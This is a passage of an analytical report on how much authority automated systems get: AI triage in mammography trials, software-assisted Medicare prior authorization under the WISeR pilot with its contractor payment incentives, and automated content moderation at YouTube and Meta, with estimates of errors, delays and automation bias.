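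That adjustment matters a lot because radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each scan, so the scans weren't assigned to groups at random. Some radiologists used the viewer to read the scans the AI had labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which put too many suspicious scans in the control group. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to give the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given who read them and whether the AI had labelled them normal.

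Before adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, and they recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. The adjustment more than doubled the apparent gain in detection and turned a 16% increase in recalls into a slight decrease. The change in recalls may mean that the radiologists who used the AI most also tended to recall more women.

Some adjustment was necessary, and several other methods gave similar results. But as in the TREWS sepsis study, adjustment cannot remove differences that nobody recorded, such as a radiologist switching software because a scan labelled normal looked odd. MASAI's random assignment avoids this problem. PRAIM had also not yet counted interval cancers, and at least one of its authors works for Vara. PRAIM's main advantage is its breadth, with 119 radiologists and five makes of X-ray machine.

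### When the suggestion is wrong

Both studies measured the overall effect of a model that is usually right. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested what radiologists do when the model is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings, with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

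The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of scans when the suggestion was correct, but for only 20% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists dropped from 81% to 25%, and very experienced ones from 82% to 46%. Experience helped, but the very experienced group had only five members, who averaged more than 15 years in the field, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

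These drops are too large to apply directly to a screening programme. The researchers first showed the radiologists ten correct suggestions, which gave them reason to trust the system, and then made 30% of the test suggestions wrong. The radiologists never rated the scans without suggestions, so some of the errors may have come from difficult images. A wrong BI-RADS category also does not always lead to a wrong recall decision. In an ordinary programme, a second reader or a consensus meeting can correct some mistakes.

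A newer experiment included the missing comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that ten readers assessed 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. On cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. But on healthy scans the AI wrongly marked, their specificity improved from 21% to 39%. This was a small pilot study with deliberately difficult cases, but it suggests that an AI's failure to mark a cancer can do more damage than a false alarm.

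PRAIM may show the same problem. Among scans that the AI labelled normal, radiologists in the AI group found 1.3 cancers per 10,000. Radiologists in the control group, who did not use the AI viewer for their reports, found 2.3. The label may have made those who saw it less careful, but these rates are based on 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists' choice of software could also explain the difference.

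In MASAI, a single radiologist, who usually knew the score was low, read 92% of the scans, so automation bias probably caused some misses there too. But many of the missed cancers would have appeared later as interval cancers, which were no more common in the AI group. The system's benefits apparently outweighed any such harm.

### Clearing scans with no human reader

The newest prospective evidence on letting a model clear scans without a radiologist comes from AITIC, a Spanish trial published in March 2026. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that the trial applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women in Córdoba. In one, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, the AI system Transpara cleared every scan it scored from 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

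The AI strategy needed 22,768 readings instead of 62,602, a reduction of 63.6%. It found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for double reading, but raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (2026) that the recall rate still met the trial's noninferiority test. If the trial allowed a relative increase of only 5%, as OncoDaily reports, that cannot be right, because the actual increase was about 15%.

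The two strategies together found 252 cancers, and the AI strategy missed 24 of them. The AI had cleared 11 of these scans. The other 13 scored high enough for two radiologists to read them with AI support. The extra cancers came from scans that radiologists read, so clearing the others did not produce the gain in detection. A programme could keep that gain, and perhaps find the 11 as well, by having radiologists read everything, but it would lose the savings.

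In AITIC, two radiologists also read every woman's scan in the usual way, so no woman depended on the AI's clearance. This made the trial safer, but it also meant the researchers could not measure how many interval cancers would follow if no radiologist read the scans the AI cleared.

### What a clearing threshold would miss

The published counts are enough for a rough estimate. If the AI clears n of N women, and radiologists found c cancers among those n, then per 10,000 women the programme would

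miss 10,000 × c/N cancers and save 2 × 10,000 × n/N readings

compared with double reading. For MASAI's scores of 1 to 7, this gives 10,000 × 6/39,996 = 1.5 cancers and 2 × 10,000 × 30,464/39,996 = about 15,200 readings.

| Threshold | Scans cleared | Cancers missed per 10,000 women | Readings saved per 10,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI interim results, scores 1–7 | 76% | 1.5 | 15,200 |
| PRAIM, normal label | 57% | 1.0 | 11,300 |
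| AITIC, scores 1–7 | 64% | 3.5 | 12,700 |
| AITIC, ordinary mammograms only | 62% | 1.2 | 12,400 |
| AITIC, tomosynthesis only | 66% | 6.4 | 13,100 |

Tomosynthesis combines X-rays from several angles into a layered image. Nine of the 11 cancers that the AI cleared in AITIC were in tomosynthesis scans, so a threshold that works on ordinary mammograms may clear too many of these scans. For ordinary mammograms, the three studies give fairly similar estimates of 1 to 1.5 missed cancers per 10,000 women, although each estimate rests on few cases. Screening in MASAI found about 61 cancers per 10,000 women, so missing 1.5 of them would be a loss of around 2.5%.

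The MASAI estimate is probably somewhat low, because it counts only cancers found by a single radiologist who knew the score was low. The saving is smaller if a programme already uses MASAI's routing, because these scans then get one reading instead of two. Clearing them would then save about 7,600 readings.

The argument for clearing low-scoring scans without a radiologist is that radiologists find so few cancers in them. At 50 scans an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would spend about 100 hours on low-scoring scans to find one cancer. In the same time, a radiologist doing second readings under the traditional system would find about two.

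One objection is that a radiologist may know something the image does not show. Among women with scores of 1 to 9 in MASAI's interim results, 114 of the 440 recalls were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A program that uses only the image could clear these women, so a fixed rule should send anyone who reports a symptom to a radiologist, whatever her score. Lång and colleagues also note that it is legally and ethically uncertain whether AI may read scans alone.

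It would also be hard to tell whether the threshold was still working, because interval cancers occur even when radiologists have read the scan. In the sample studied in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023), 36% of interval cancers had AI scores of 1 to 7, and human readers had not found those cancers at screening either. Once a programme let the model clear scans, nobody could easily tell which interval cancers a radiologist would have caught.

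A small audit could easily fail to detect even a doubling of the miss rate. A programme that screened 100,000 women a year with MASAI's threshold would clear about 76,000 scans. If radiologists read a random 5% of those, they would expect to find fewer than one cancer a year.

Changes in the data are easier to detect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a live test of Google's system at 12 British sites, where it did not affect patients' care. The researchers could tell from 9,266 cases that the new data differed enough from the earlier data for the system to need a new threshold. They did not have to wait for missed cancers to appear.

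## Medicare prior authorization: a clinician must review every denial

In the MASAI screening trial, the model could decide how many radiologists read a scan but could not clear a woman by itself. A US government pilot goes further by letting software approve a request for medical treatment with no human involved, but a clinician must review every refusal. This is one-sided authority, in which a model may give one answer on its own but not the other.

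Under prior authorization, a doctor must get an insurer's approval before a treatment, or the insurer will not pay for it. It can prevent unnecessary care, but it can also delay or block care that patients need. Private insurers use it routinely, but traditional Medicare, the federal insurance program for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, has rarely used it.

In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. It runs until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and a different technology company handles requests in each state. It applies to 13 kinds of service that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, including steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. KFF's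 *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) estimates that about 207,500 of the 6.4 million people in traditional Medicare in these states received one of the services in 2024.

### From request to appeal

A Texas doctor who wants to give a patient a spinal injection sends the request and medical records to Cohere Health, the contractor for Texas. According to the Texas Medical Association's *WISeR's Texas Administrators Coordinate with TMA to Ease Transition*, Cohere's portal checks the documents as they arrive and prompts for any that are missing. Requests that the software flags go to a clinician.

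Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), the contractor applies Medicare's existing coverage rules and sends its decision to the doctor, the patient and the regional company that processes Medicare claims. After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician.

She can also treat the patient anyway and bill Medicare, but the claims company will deny the bill. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no one can appeal until then. If a doctor skips prior authorization, the same contractor reviews the bill before Medicare pays, which can take weeks or months.

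### What the clinician must do

The CMS document allows contractors to use software for approvals but requires a human clinician "with relevant clinical expertise" in the service to review refusals. In a press release, CMS goes slightly further and promises that licensed clinicians will make the final decision.

Neither statement says how long a review should take, how many a clinician may do in a day, or whether the clinician should form an opinion before seeing the software's result. CMS officials gave no further detail when they took questions in July 2025, according to the law firm Reed Smith. A clinician could therefore study the whole record or glance at the software's findings and agree.

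In *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), the head of Humata Health, Oklahoma's contractor, says that "under no circumstance ever can our computers say 'no'". But software that can only approve requests still determines who has to wait, because it can withhold approval. Automation bias could also make clinicians more likely to refuse a request if they know the software did not approve it.

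One-sided authority does less to prevent fraud and waste, which the pilot is meant to reduce. If the software wrongly approves an unnecessary procedure, no clinician has to review it, and CMS may not audit the contractor's decision until after the procedure. The arrangement makes sense if wrongly refusing a patient is worse than paying for some unnecessary care.

### What the Texas figures measure

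The best-known early results come from Texas. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reported in June 2026 that Cohere approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review. These figures don't establish that physicians overturned more than half of the software's refusals.

Suppose there were 1,000 requests. Cohere approved 620 at first and another 220 later, leaving 160 without approval. The software may have approved the 620 and sent the other 380 to clinicians, who approved 220, or 58%. In that case the software refused nothing, so the later approvals didn't reverse any of its decisions.

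Alternatively, the 620 may include requests that clinicians approved. The later 220 would then be requests that Cohere had formally refused and that doctors resubmitted or disputed. A second human reviewer might have reversed the first, perhaps because the doctor had supplied a missing document. In that case, we could not use the figures to determine how often clinicians disagreed with the software.

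The published descriptions do not settle the matter. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) says the physician review followed "initial non-authorization", which could describe either possibility. According to the Texas Medical Association's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise*, Cohere says it approves most online submissions in real time, which fits the first possibility a little better. Both accounts of the approval rates rely on the same *Washington Post* reporting, and neither gives the number of requests or the exact period.

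PYMNTS compares these rates with Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, where insurers fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024. A lower rate in WISeR is unsurprising because CMS chose services it suspected doctors were overusing.

### Refusals and delays in the first months

Most of what is known about the other states comes from a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the first thousand or so pages. A later batch contains CMS's warning letters to four of the six contractors, and *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) summarizes those letters.

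| State and contractor | CMS's complaint | Contractor's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, Genzeon | On February 6, 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most causes |
| Ohio, Innovaccer | On February 20, the portal had missed an extended deadline of February 5 | None released |
| Arizona, Zyter | On February 27, CMS had learned that Zyter had sent no decision letters | Blamed a late start and technical faults, and said it met deadlines as of February 28 |
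| Washington, Virtix | On March 17, decision letters were blank or incomplete, and "denial patterns" raised questions | None released |

Contractors were supposed to decide within three days. According to EFF, one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. EFF does not give the total number of requests, which we would need to calculate a refusal rate. The 20,000 refusals may also include some that a contractor later reversed.

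Hospitals in Washington also reported long delays. Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* includes an April survey of 16 hospitals, in which waits grew from about two weeks to between four and eight. The report describes this in one place as the wait for approval and in another as the time to complete the procedure. At the University of Washington's hospitals, replies took 15 to 20 days on average.

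Cantwell also describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old with severe back pain. Virtix refused his spinal injection on March 4 and approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first request. Cantwell is a Democratic senator who opposes the pilot, and hospitals lose money when Medicare refuses treatments, but CMS's own letters describe similar delays.

### Bad software or a bad launch?

Most of the documented failures had little to do with medical judgment. PYMNTS reports that doctors in Arizona received approvals, but Medicare then refused to pay them because the tracking number required with each bill often arrived days later. Virtix's portal showed a request's progress only to the employee who had submitted it, so colleagues couldn't follow up if that person was away.

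CMS allowed only six months between announcing the pilot and starting it. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. An approval rate from that period would therefore not measure the quality of its AI. Automatic approval also didn't guarantee a prompt response. In March, one provider complained of waiting more than six weeks for a tracking number.

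Virtix's high refusal rate may mean that its software flagged too many sound requests or that its clinicians refused too readily, but the public records do not show which. To find out, CMS would need the software's result and the clinician's decision for every request. It could also have contractors mix some software-approved requests into the clinicians' queue without telling the clinicians which they were. If clinicians refused many of those too, the software's flags would be unlikely to explain the high refusal rate.

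### Contractors earn money when Medicare doesn't pay

CMS pays each contractor a percentage of the spending that its refusals avert. In simplified form, its pay for one service is

payment = k × L × C × (1 − d) × Q.

Here L is the number of refusals that never lead to a paid claim, and C is the average regional claim for that service over the previous 12 months. The variable d is the share of claims that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary before the pilot, k is the contractor's percentage, and Q is an adjustment for quality.

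CMS's document does not specify k. If k were 10%, d were 3% and the average claim were $1,000, each denial that stood would earn the contractor $97 before the quality adjustment, and an approval would earn nothing.

The contractor can refuse a request only after a clinician reviews it, and the cost of that review affects how cautious the contractor wants its software to be. If a review costs $50, sending the $1,000 request to a clinician is profitable when the chance of a lasting refusal is above 52%. Below that, the contractor saves money by letting the software approve the request.

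The result is different for expensive services such as nerve stimulators, where KFF found that claims averaged $17,200 in 2024. On the same assumptions, the contractor would earn about $1,670 from a lasting refusal, so review would be profitable at a 3% chance of refusal. The contractor would gain by sending nearly all of these requests to clinicians, and by hiring clinicians who refuse readily.

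The payment rule can therefore defeat the purpose of one-sided authority. Requiring a person to make refusals protects patients only if that person is willing to approve requests the software did not approve, and here the person works for a company that earns more from refusals. The records released so far do not show that any contractor set its software or instructed its clinicians to increase its earnings this way.

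There is a reasonable case for paying contractors this way. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them a reason to provide too many. CMS cites an estimate that Medicare spent $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. The regional claims companies are paid only the cost of their reviews, so they have less reason to look for waste.

### How far the safeguards help

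CMS tries to pay only for refusals that last, so a contractor has little to gain financially from wrongly refusing a doctor who resubmits or appeals. If a doctor repeats a request within 120 days and the contractor refuses it each time, the contractor is paid once. CMS can hold that payment for up to a year to see whether the refusal stands, and it takes the money back if the doctor later wins an appeal. The contractor also bears the cost of processing resubmissions, according to the law firm Katten.

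A refusal is more profitable for the contractor when the patient gives up on the treatment. An appeal is possible only after the patient has been treated and Medicare has denied the bill, so someone must first risk having to pay for the treatment. If the patient goes without it, there is no appeal and the contractor keeps its payment, even if the refusal was wrong.

CMS also scores contractors on speed, the accuracy of their decisions in audits, and the experience of doctors and patients. But EFF reports that a low score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%. A contractor that lost 10% of its pay would still earn more overall if the behavior that lowered its score increased lasting refusals by more than about 11%. With a 5% penalty, the increase would only have to exceed about 5%.

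CMS can also withhold payments, as it threatened to do with Innovaccer, or remove a contractor from the pilot. These stronger penalties could outweigh the incentive, but only if auditors identify the unjustified refusals. A missing portal is much easier to notice than an unjustified refusal that nobody disputes. Medicare has had trouble with similar incentives before. According to DLA Piper, earlier audits by companies paid on contingency produced many denials and a large backlog of appeals.

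### Who now makes the decision

In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress as a new rule. One reason given in GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) was that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims.

The authority to decide moved from the regional claims companies to the technology contractors. The claims companies still formally approve or deny each bill, but they must follow the contractor's decision, much as German banks almost always followed a low credit score. GAO listed the clinician requirement among the measures meant to reduce errors and said the pilot's effect on coverage decisions was still unclear. It did not find that authority had moved from clinicians to software.

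The Department of Health and Human Services had argued that the pilot was voluntary. GAO replied that doctors' participation was "largely involuntary", because they can only choose between requesting authorization in advance and having a contractor review the claim afterwards. Medicare had previously reviewed only a small share of claims before payment.

### How doctors have responded

Counts of denials don't include patients whose doctors never request authorization. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes a JAMA study by Neprash and Barnett that compared the use of services in the six pilot states with use elsewhere. In the pilot's first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 7% in the six states but rose by 14% elsewhere. Use of other WISeR services fell by 22% in the six states and by 4% elsewhere.

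Services that CMS had planned to include but left out changed little in either group, which makes it more likely that prior authorization caused the decline. The data came from electronic health records and included patients outside Medicare, so they do not measure the effect on Medicare patients alone.

The study could not determine whether the missing treatments were necessary. Some patients may have avoided a useless injection, while others may have gone without relief or switched to a riskier treatment. CMS says it may watch for increases in surgery or new prescriptions for pain medication. The effect weakened in the second quarter, possibly because contractors had cleared their backlogs or doctors had learned how to get requests approved.

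Doctors have good reason to learn which documents are required, and Cohere's chief medical officer expects approval rates to rise as they do. A rising rate might reflect better paperwork rather than better choices of treatment. It could also mean that doctors have stopped requesting treatments they expect the contractor to refuse. Both are ordinary responses to a new rule and don't imply that doctors are misrepresenting their patients' conditions.

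CMS planned to add another incentive in July by exempting doctors whose requests succeed at least 90% of the time. The Texas Medical Association's *WISeR to Roll Out Gold-Card Program for Texas Physicians July 6* reports that Cohere's system automatically approves requests and claims from these doctors for a year. The exemption saves careful doctors a lot of work. But a doctor close to the threshold may avoid submitting a justified request for an unusual patient, and one who has passed it can submit doubtful requests with little immediate risk. CMS can withdraw the exemption if a later review of claims finds problems.

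### Private insurers and state laws

The clinician requirement responds to a dispute that began with private insurers. In 2023, patients filed a class action against UnitedHealth, alleging that the nH Predict algorithm overrode doctors' recommendations and denied elderly people stays in care facilities. KFF describes congressional investigations and lawsuits over several large insurers' use of algorithms that sharply increased denials of care after a hospital stay and often ran without human oversight.

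Those cases concern software that allegedly acted as the final decider on refusals, which WISeR forbids. The financial incentive is similar, though, because a private insurer also keeps money that it doesn't spend on care. Having a clinician sign the refusal doesn't remove that incentive.

Some states have written the clinician's role into law. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only physicians and other qualified professionals to decide whether care is medically necessary, and forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on the basis of medical necessity. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to personally review each denial made on that basis and use independent judgment.

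These laws are more specific than CMS's document. California's ban on delay covers software that delays a request without ever denying it, and Arizona's law covers clinicians who simply accept a recommendation. But the state laws apply to insurers that the states regulate, not to traditional Medicare. An Arizona patient with private insurance may therefore have clearer protection than a neighbor in the WISeR pilot.

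### The pilot's future in Congress

GAO's finding let opponents seek a repeal that the Senate minority could not block with a filibuster. But in July 2026, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up the resolution. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the vote followed party lines.

Some Republicans also oppose the pilot. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR. The bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, which gives opponents another chance to block the money before Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3.

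CMS may also expand the pilot. A planning document from June 2025 lists possible additions such as cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. CMS chose mostly non-urgent services for the first year because delaying them would do less harm. For more urgent services, waiting weeks for a clinician's review could harm the patient as much as a denial would.

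## Content moderation: from flagging posts to removing them

Medicare contractors may let software approve a request but not refuse it. Social networks usually give their software the opposite power. A post goes online as soon as it is uploaded, and the software can remove it without human review.

Platforms get so many posts that they can hardly avoid using software somewhere in moderation. People produce hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram every quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta removes less than 1% of them, but even 0.5% of 200 billion would be a billion removals. A platform therefore has to choose which few decisions a person will check.

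### From upload to appeal

A large platform usually starts by comparing each upload with material it has already banned. It converts an image or video into a short digital fingerprint and searches a database for the same fingerprint or a very similar one. This works well for copies of known child abuse images, which no context could make acceptable. But this method can't recognize new material, and it may remove a terrorist video that a news channel is showing in order to condemn it.

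A classifier estimates the probability that a post breaks a particular rule, and the platform sets two thresholds for this score. The software automatically removes posts that score above the upper threshold, sends those between the two to a reviewer, and leaves up those below the lower one. With thresholds of 95% and 60%, for example, the software would remove a post that scores 97%, and a person would decide about one that scores 80%. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes Facebook's standard for automatic removal as an "extremely high likelihood of violation". A user's report can also prompt a review of a post with a low score.

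Meta (2024) orders its review queue by how much harm a post could do, how quickly people are sharing it and how likely it is to break a rule. If a platform ranked posts by likelihood of breaking a rule multiplied by expected views, a post with a 30% chance and 100,000 expected views would come far ahead of one with a 90% chance and 500 views.

Posts at the bottom of such a queue may wait indefinitely. Facebook said in 2020 that its reviewers would become less likely to look at minor reports about posts that few people see. The software can escalate a post that nobody ever reviews, so a platform's escalation rate is an upper limit on its rate of human review.

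When a platform removes something, it normally notifies the author, who can appeal. At YouTube, a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision hears the appeal, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

### YouTube sends its reviewers home

YouTube normally used its classifiers as a filter. They flagged suspicious videos for human reviewers, who cleared millions of them every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). In March 2020 the pandemic emptied the offices where many of these reviewers worked.

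YouTube could flag only as many videos as its remaining reviewers could check, or let the software remove videos without review. If 600 of 1,000 flagged videos break the rules, good reviewers would remove those 600 and clear the rest. Without reviewers, the company must either remove all 1,000, including 400 wrongly, or leave the 600 harmful ones online. By the rule described earlier, removing them all is better if leaving a harmful video online is more than two-thirds as bad as wrongly removing an acceptable one.

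YouTube chose to remove more, and it accepted the most errors on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. To limit the damage to creators, it stopped issuing strikes for most removals that no person had reviewed. A strike is a penalty, and a creator who receives several can lose their channel. YouTube also assigned extra staff to appeals.

Tubefilter (2020) reported the figures for the end of 2019. Those for early 2020 come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The last column shows a much later quarter, from Google's report as it appeared in March 2025.

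| | Oct–Dec 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 9.5 million |
| Removals appealed | 109,000 | 166,000 | 325,000 | 482,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 24,000 | about 41,000 | 161,000 | 72,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 22% | 25% | 50% | 15% |
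| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

YouTube's video removals nearly doubled in spring 2020, and reinstatements roughly quadrupled. In September, YouTube said it was returning more moderation work to people. Barker and Murphy (2020) reported in the *Financial Times* that a significant proportion of the removed videos had broken no rules. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said the machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", according to Digital Trends.

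YouTube also needed its reviewers' decisions to train its classifiers. During a long period without review, the classifiers would have learned from their own unchecked removals or not learned at all. The company said it would send returning reviewers to the areas where they would make the most difference, and it didn't plan to restore the old arrangement everywhere.

This is about as close to an experiment as the public record of moderation gets, but several things changed at once. YouTube deliberately made its software stricter in some areas, so the results don't show how the same model would perform at its old thresholds. People also uploaded and watched different videos during lockdown. The first quarter of 2020 isn't a clean baseline either, because it includes the last weeks of March.

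### What appeals can show about errors

A success rate of 50% does not mean that half of the removals were wrong, since fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal. Let w be the share of removals that were wrong, and a the probability that the owner of a wrongly removed video appeals. If the people who hear appeals are always right, then

reinstatements as a share of removals = w × a.

For the spring of 2020, the left side is 1.4%. If 10% of wronged owners appealed, about 14% of removals were wrong. If only 3% appealed, about 47% were wrong.

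The same uncertainty affects any judgment of the 5.3 million extra removals. Reinstatements rose by about 120,000. If *a*, the share of wrong removals that are reinstated, is 10%, then about 1.2 million of the extra removals were wrong, or about a quarter, and the software mostly caught real violations that YouTube would otherwise have missed or reached later. If *a* is 3%, then about 4 million were wrong, or three-quarters, and the software mostly removed videos that broke no rules.

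Changes over time are somewhat more informative. If a stayed the same, the share of wrong removals about doubled between the two quarters. But an owner who receives no strike has less reason to appeal, so a may well have fallen, in which case the increase was larger.

The success rate of appeals is a worse guide, because it also depends on how many people appeal against correct removals. It fell from 25% in early 2020 to 15% in the later quarter, even though YouTube reversed a slightly larger share of its removals (0.8%, up from 0.7%). Owners appealed almost twice as often in the later quarter, and many of the additional appeals apparently had little merit.

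The counts are also less exact than they look. Creators have 30 days to appeal, so some appeals fall in the quarter after the removal. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* reports that the number of reinstatements for the third quarter of 2023 was corrected from 31,183 to 26,483 because of software bugs. Google also revised the appeal and reinstatement data for the end of 2019, but the table shows the figures as first published.

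Nobody appeals when a platform leaves a harmful video online, just as nobody appeals when a bank grants a loan it should have refused, so YouTube estimates these misses by having people check a sample of views. The Washington Post's *YouTube argues it's getting better at removing hate speech* reports that 0.16% to 0.18% of views in the last quarter of 2020 were of videos that broke the rules. Comparing this measure before, during and after the lockdown would be a better test of what the extra removals achieved.

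A platform can also use a sample to measure wrong removals, because it can look at a removed post again, whereas a bank seldom learns how a declined payment would have turned out. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company has people relabel a sample of removed content and calculates the share that broke its rules. Two people may label an item, and a third settles any disagreement.

This method doesn't depend on who appeals, but Meta chooses the labelers and the rules they apply. A removal that follows a bad rule still counts as correct. The measure covers most but not all of Meta's enforcement.

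In late 2025, this method found that about one in ten of Meta's removals was wrong. If YouTube had the same error rate in the later quarter, appeals restored only about one in 13 of the videos it wrongly removed. The companies differ too much for this to be a real estimate, but it gives some idea of how many errors an appeals process could miss.

### Meta asks its software for more confidence

YouTube had removed more content and accepted the mistakes, but in January 2025 Meta made roughly the opposite choice. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that automatic filters would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, and that Meta would wait for somebody to report less severe ones. The filters would also "require much higher confidence before taking down content", according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*.

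Meta also began switching off error-prone automated systems while it worked on them, Social Media Today reported. At the same time, it began letting language models take posts out of the review queue when they were sure that no violation had occurred, according to eMarketer's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. The model alone decides that those posts stay up.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that mistakes in the US fell by half within months, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the drop at more than 75%. Fewer mistakes do not necessarily mean better judgment. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 200 of them wrongly, then raises its threshold and removes only 250, 50 of them wrongly. Its mistakes have fallen by 75%, but one removal in five is still wrong, and 600 more real violations stay online.

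Precision, the share of removals that are correct, avoids this problem. It was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. By mid-2026 it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Instagram seems to have improved noticeably, but precision can rise either because the software gets better or because it leaves difficult cases alone.

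Meta's estimates of prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating material, help distinguish these. Most categories changed little, and the clearest exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook. The early figures come from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, and some of the later ones from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

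| Quarter | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | 0.09% | More people shared it, and Meta was trying to make fewer mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

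The share roughly tripled in 18 months. The higher threshold may not have caused the increase, since a war can fill a platform with violent images, and a change in labeling can alter the estimate without any change in what people see. But Meta attributed part of the first rise to its effort to avoid mistakes, which is an effect one would expect from a higher threshold. Bullying and harassment on Facebook also rose slightly that quarter, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March.

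Another risk of automatic removal is that a fault in shared software can affect every post it handles until somebody notices, whereas a careless reviewer affects only the posts in one queue. For a very brief period in late 2025, for example, a bug more than doubled Meta's wrong removals.

### Language models take over the review queue

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years. It would rely less on outside firms such as Accenture, which had long supplied reviewers, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says a model will take over only after it consistently outperforms the existing system in tests. People will still write the rules, evaluate the models and make the final decision when someone appeals a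 disabled account.

By June, language models had taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review that year, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) reports that Meta aimed to replace more than 90% of review work for some formats by the end of the year.

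In the two-threshold pipeline, uncertain posts used to go from a model to a person. Many now go to a second model, which is the final decider for the posts it settles. The second check helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first. If both models misread the same dialect, the second will confirm the first one's error.

Meta reported that, in tests, a system for detecting sexual solicitation caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught. In November, Meta said that the new systems overall made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations, so the sexual solicitation result was evidently not typical.

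Meta employees gave the *Guardian* a very different account, which Harrison Dupré (2026) summarizes in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and models that misunderstood nuance, especially outside English. They also said wronged users found it harder to get help.

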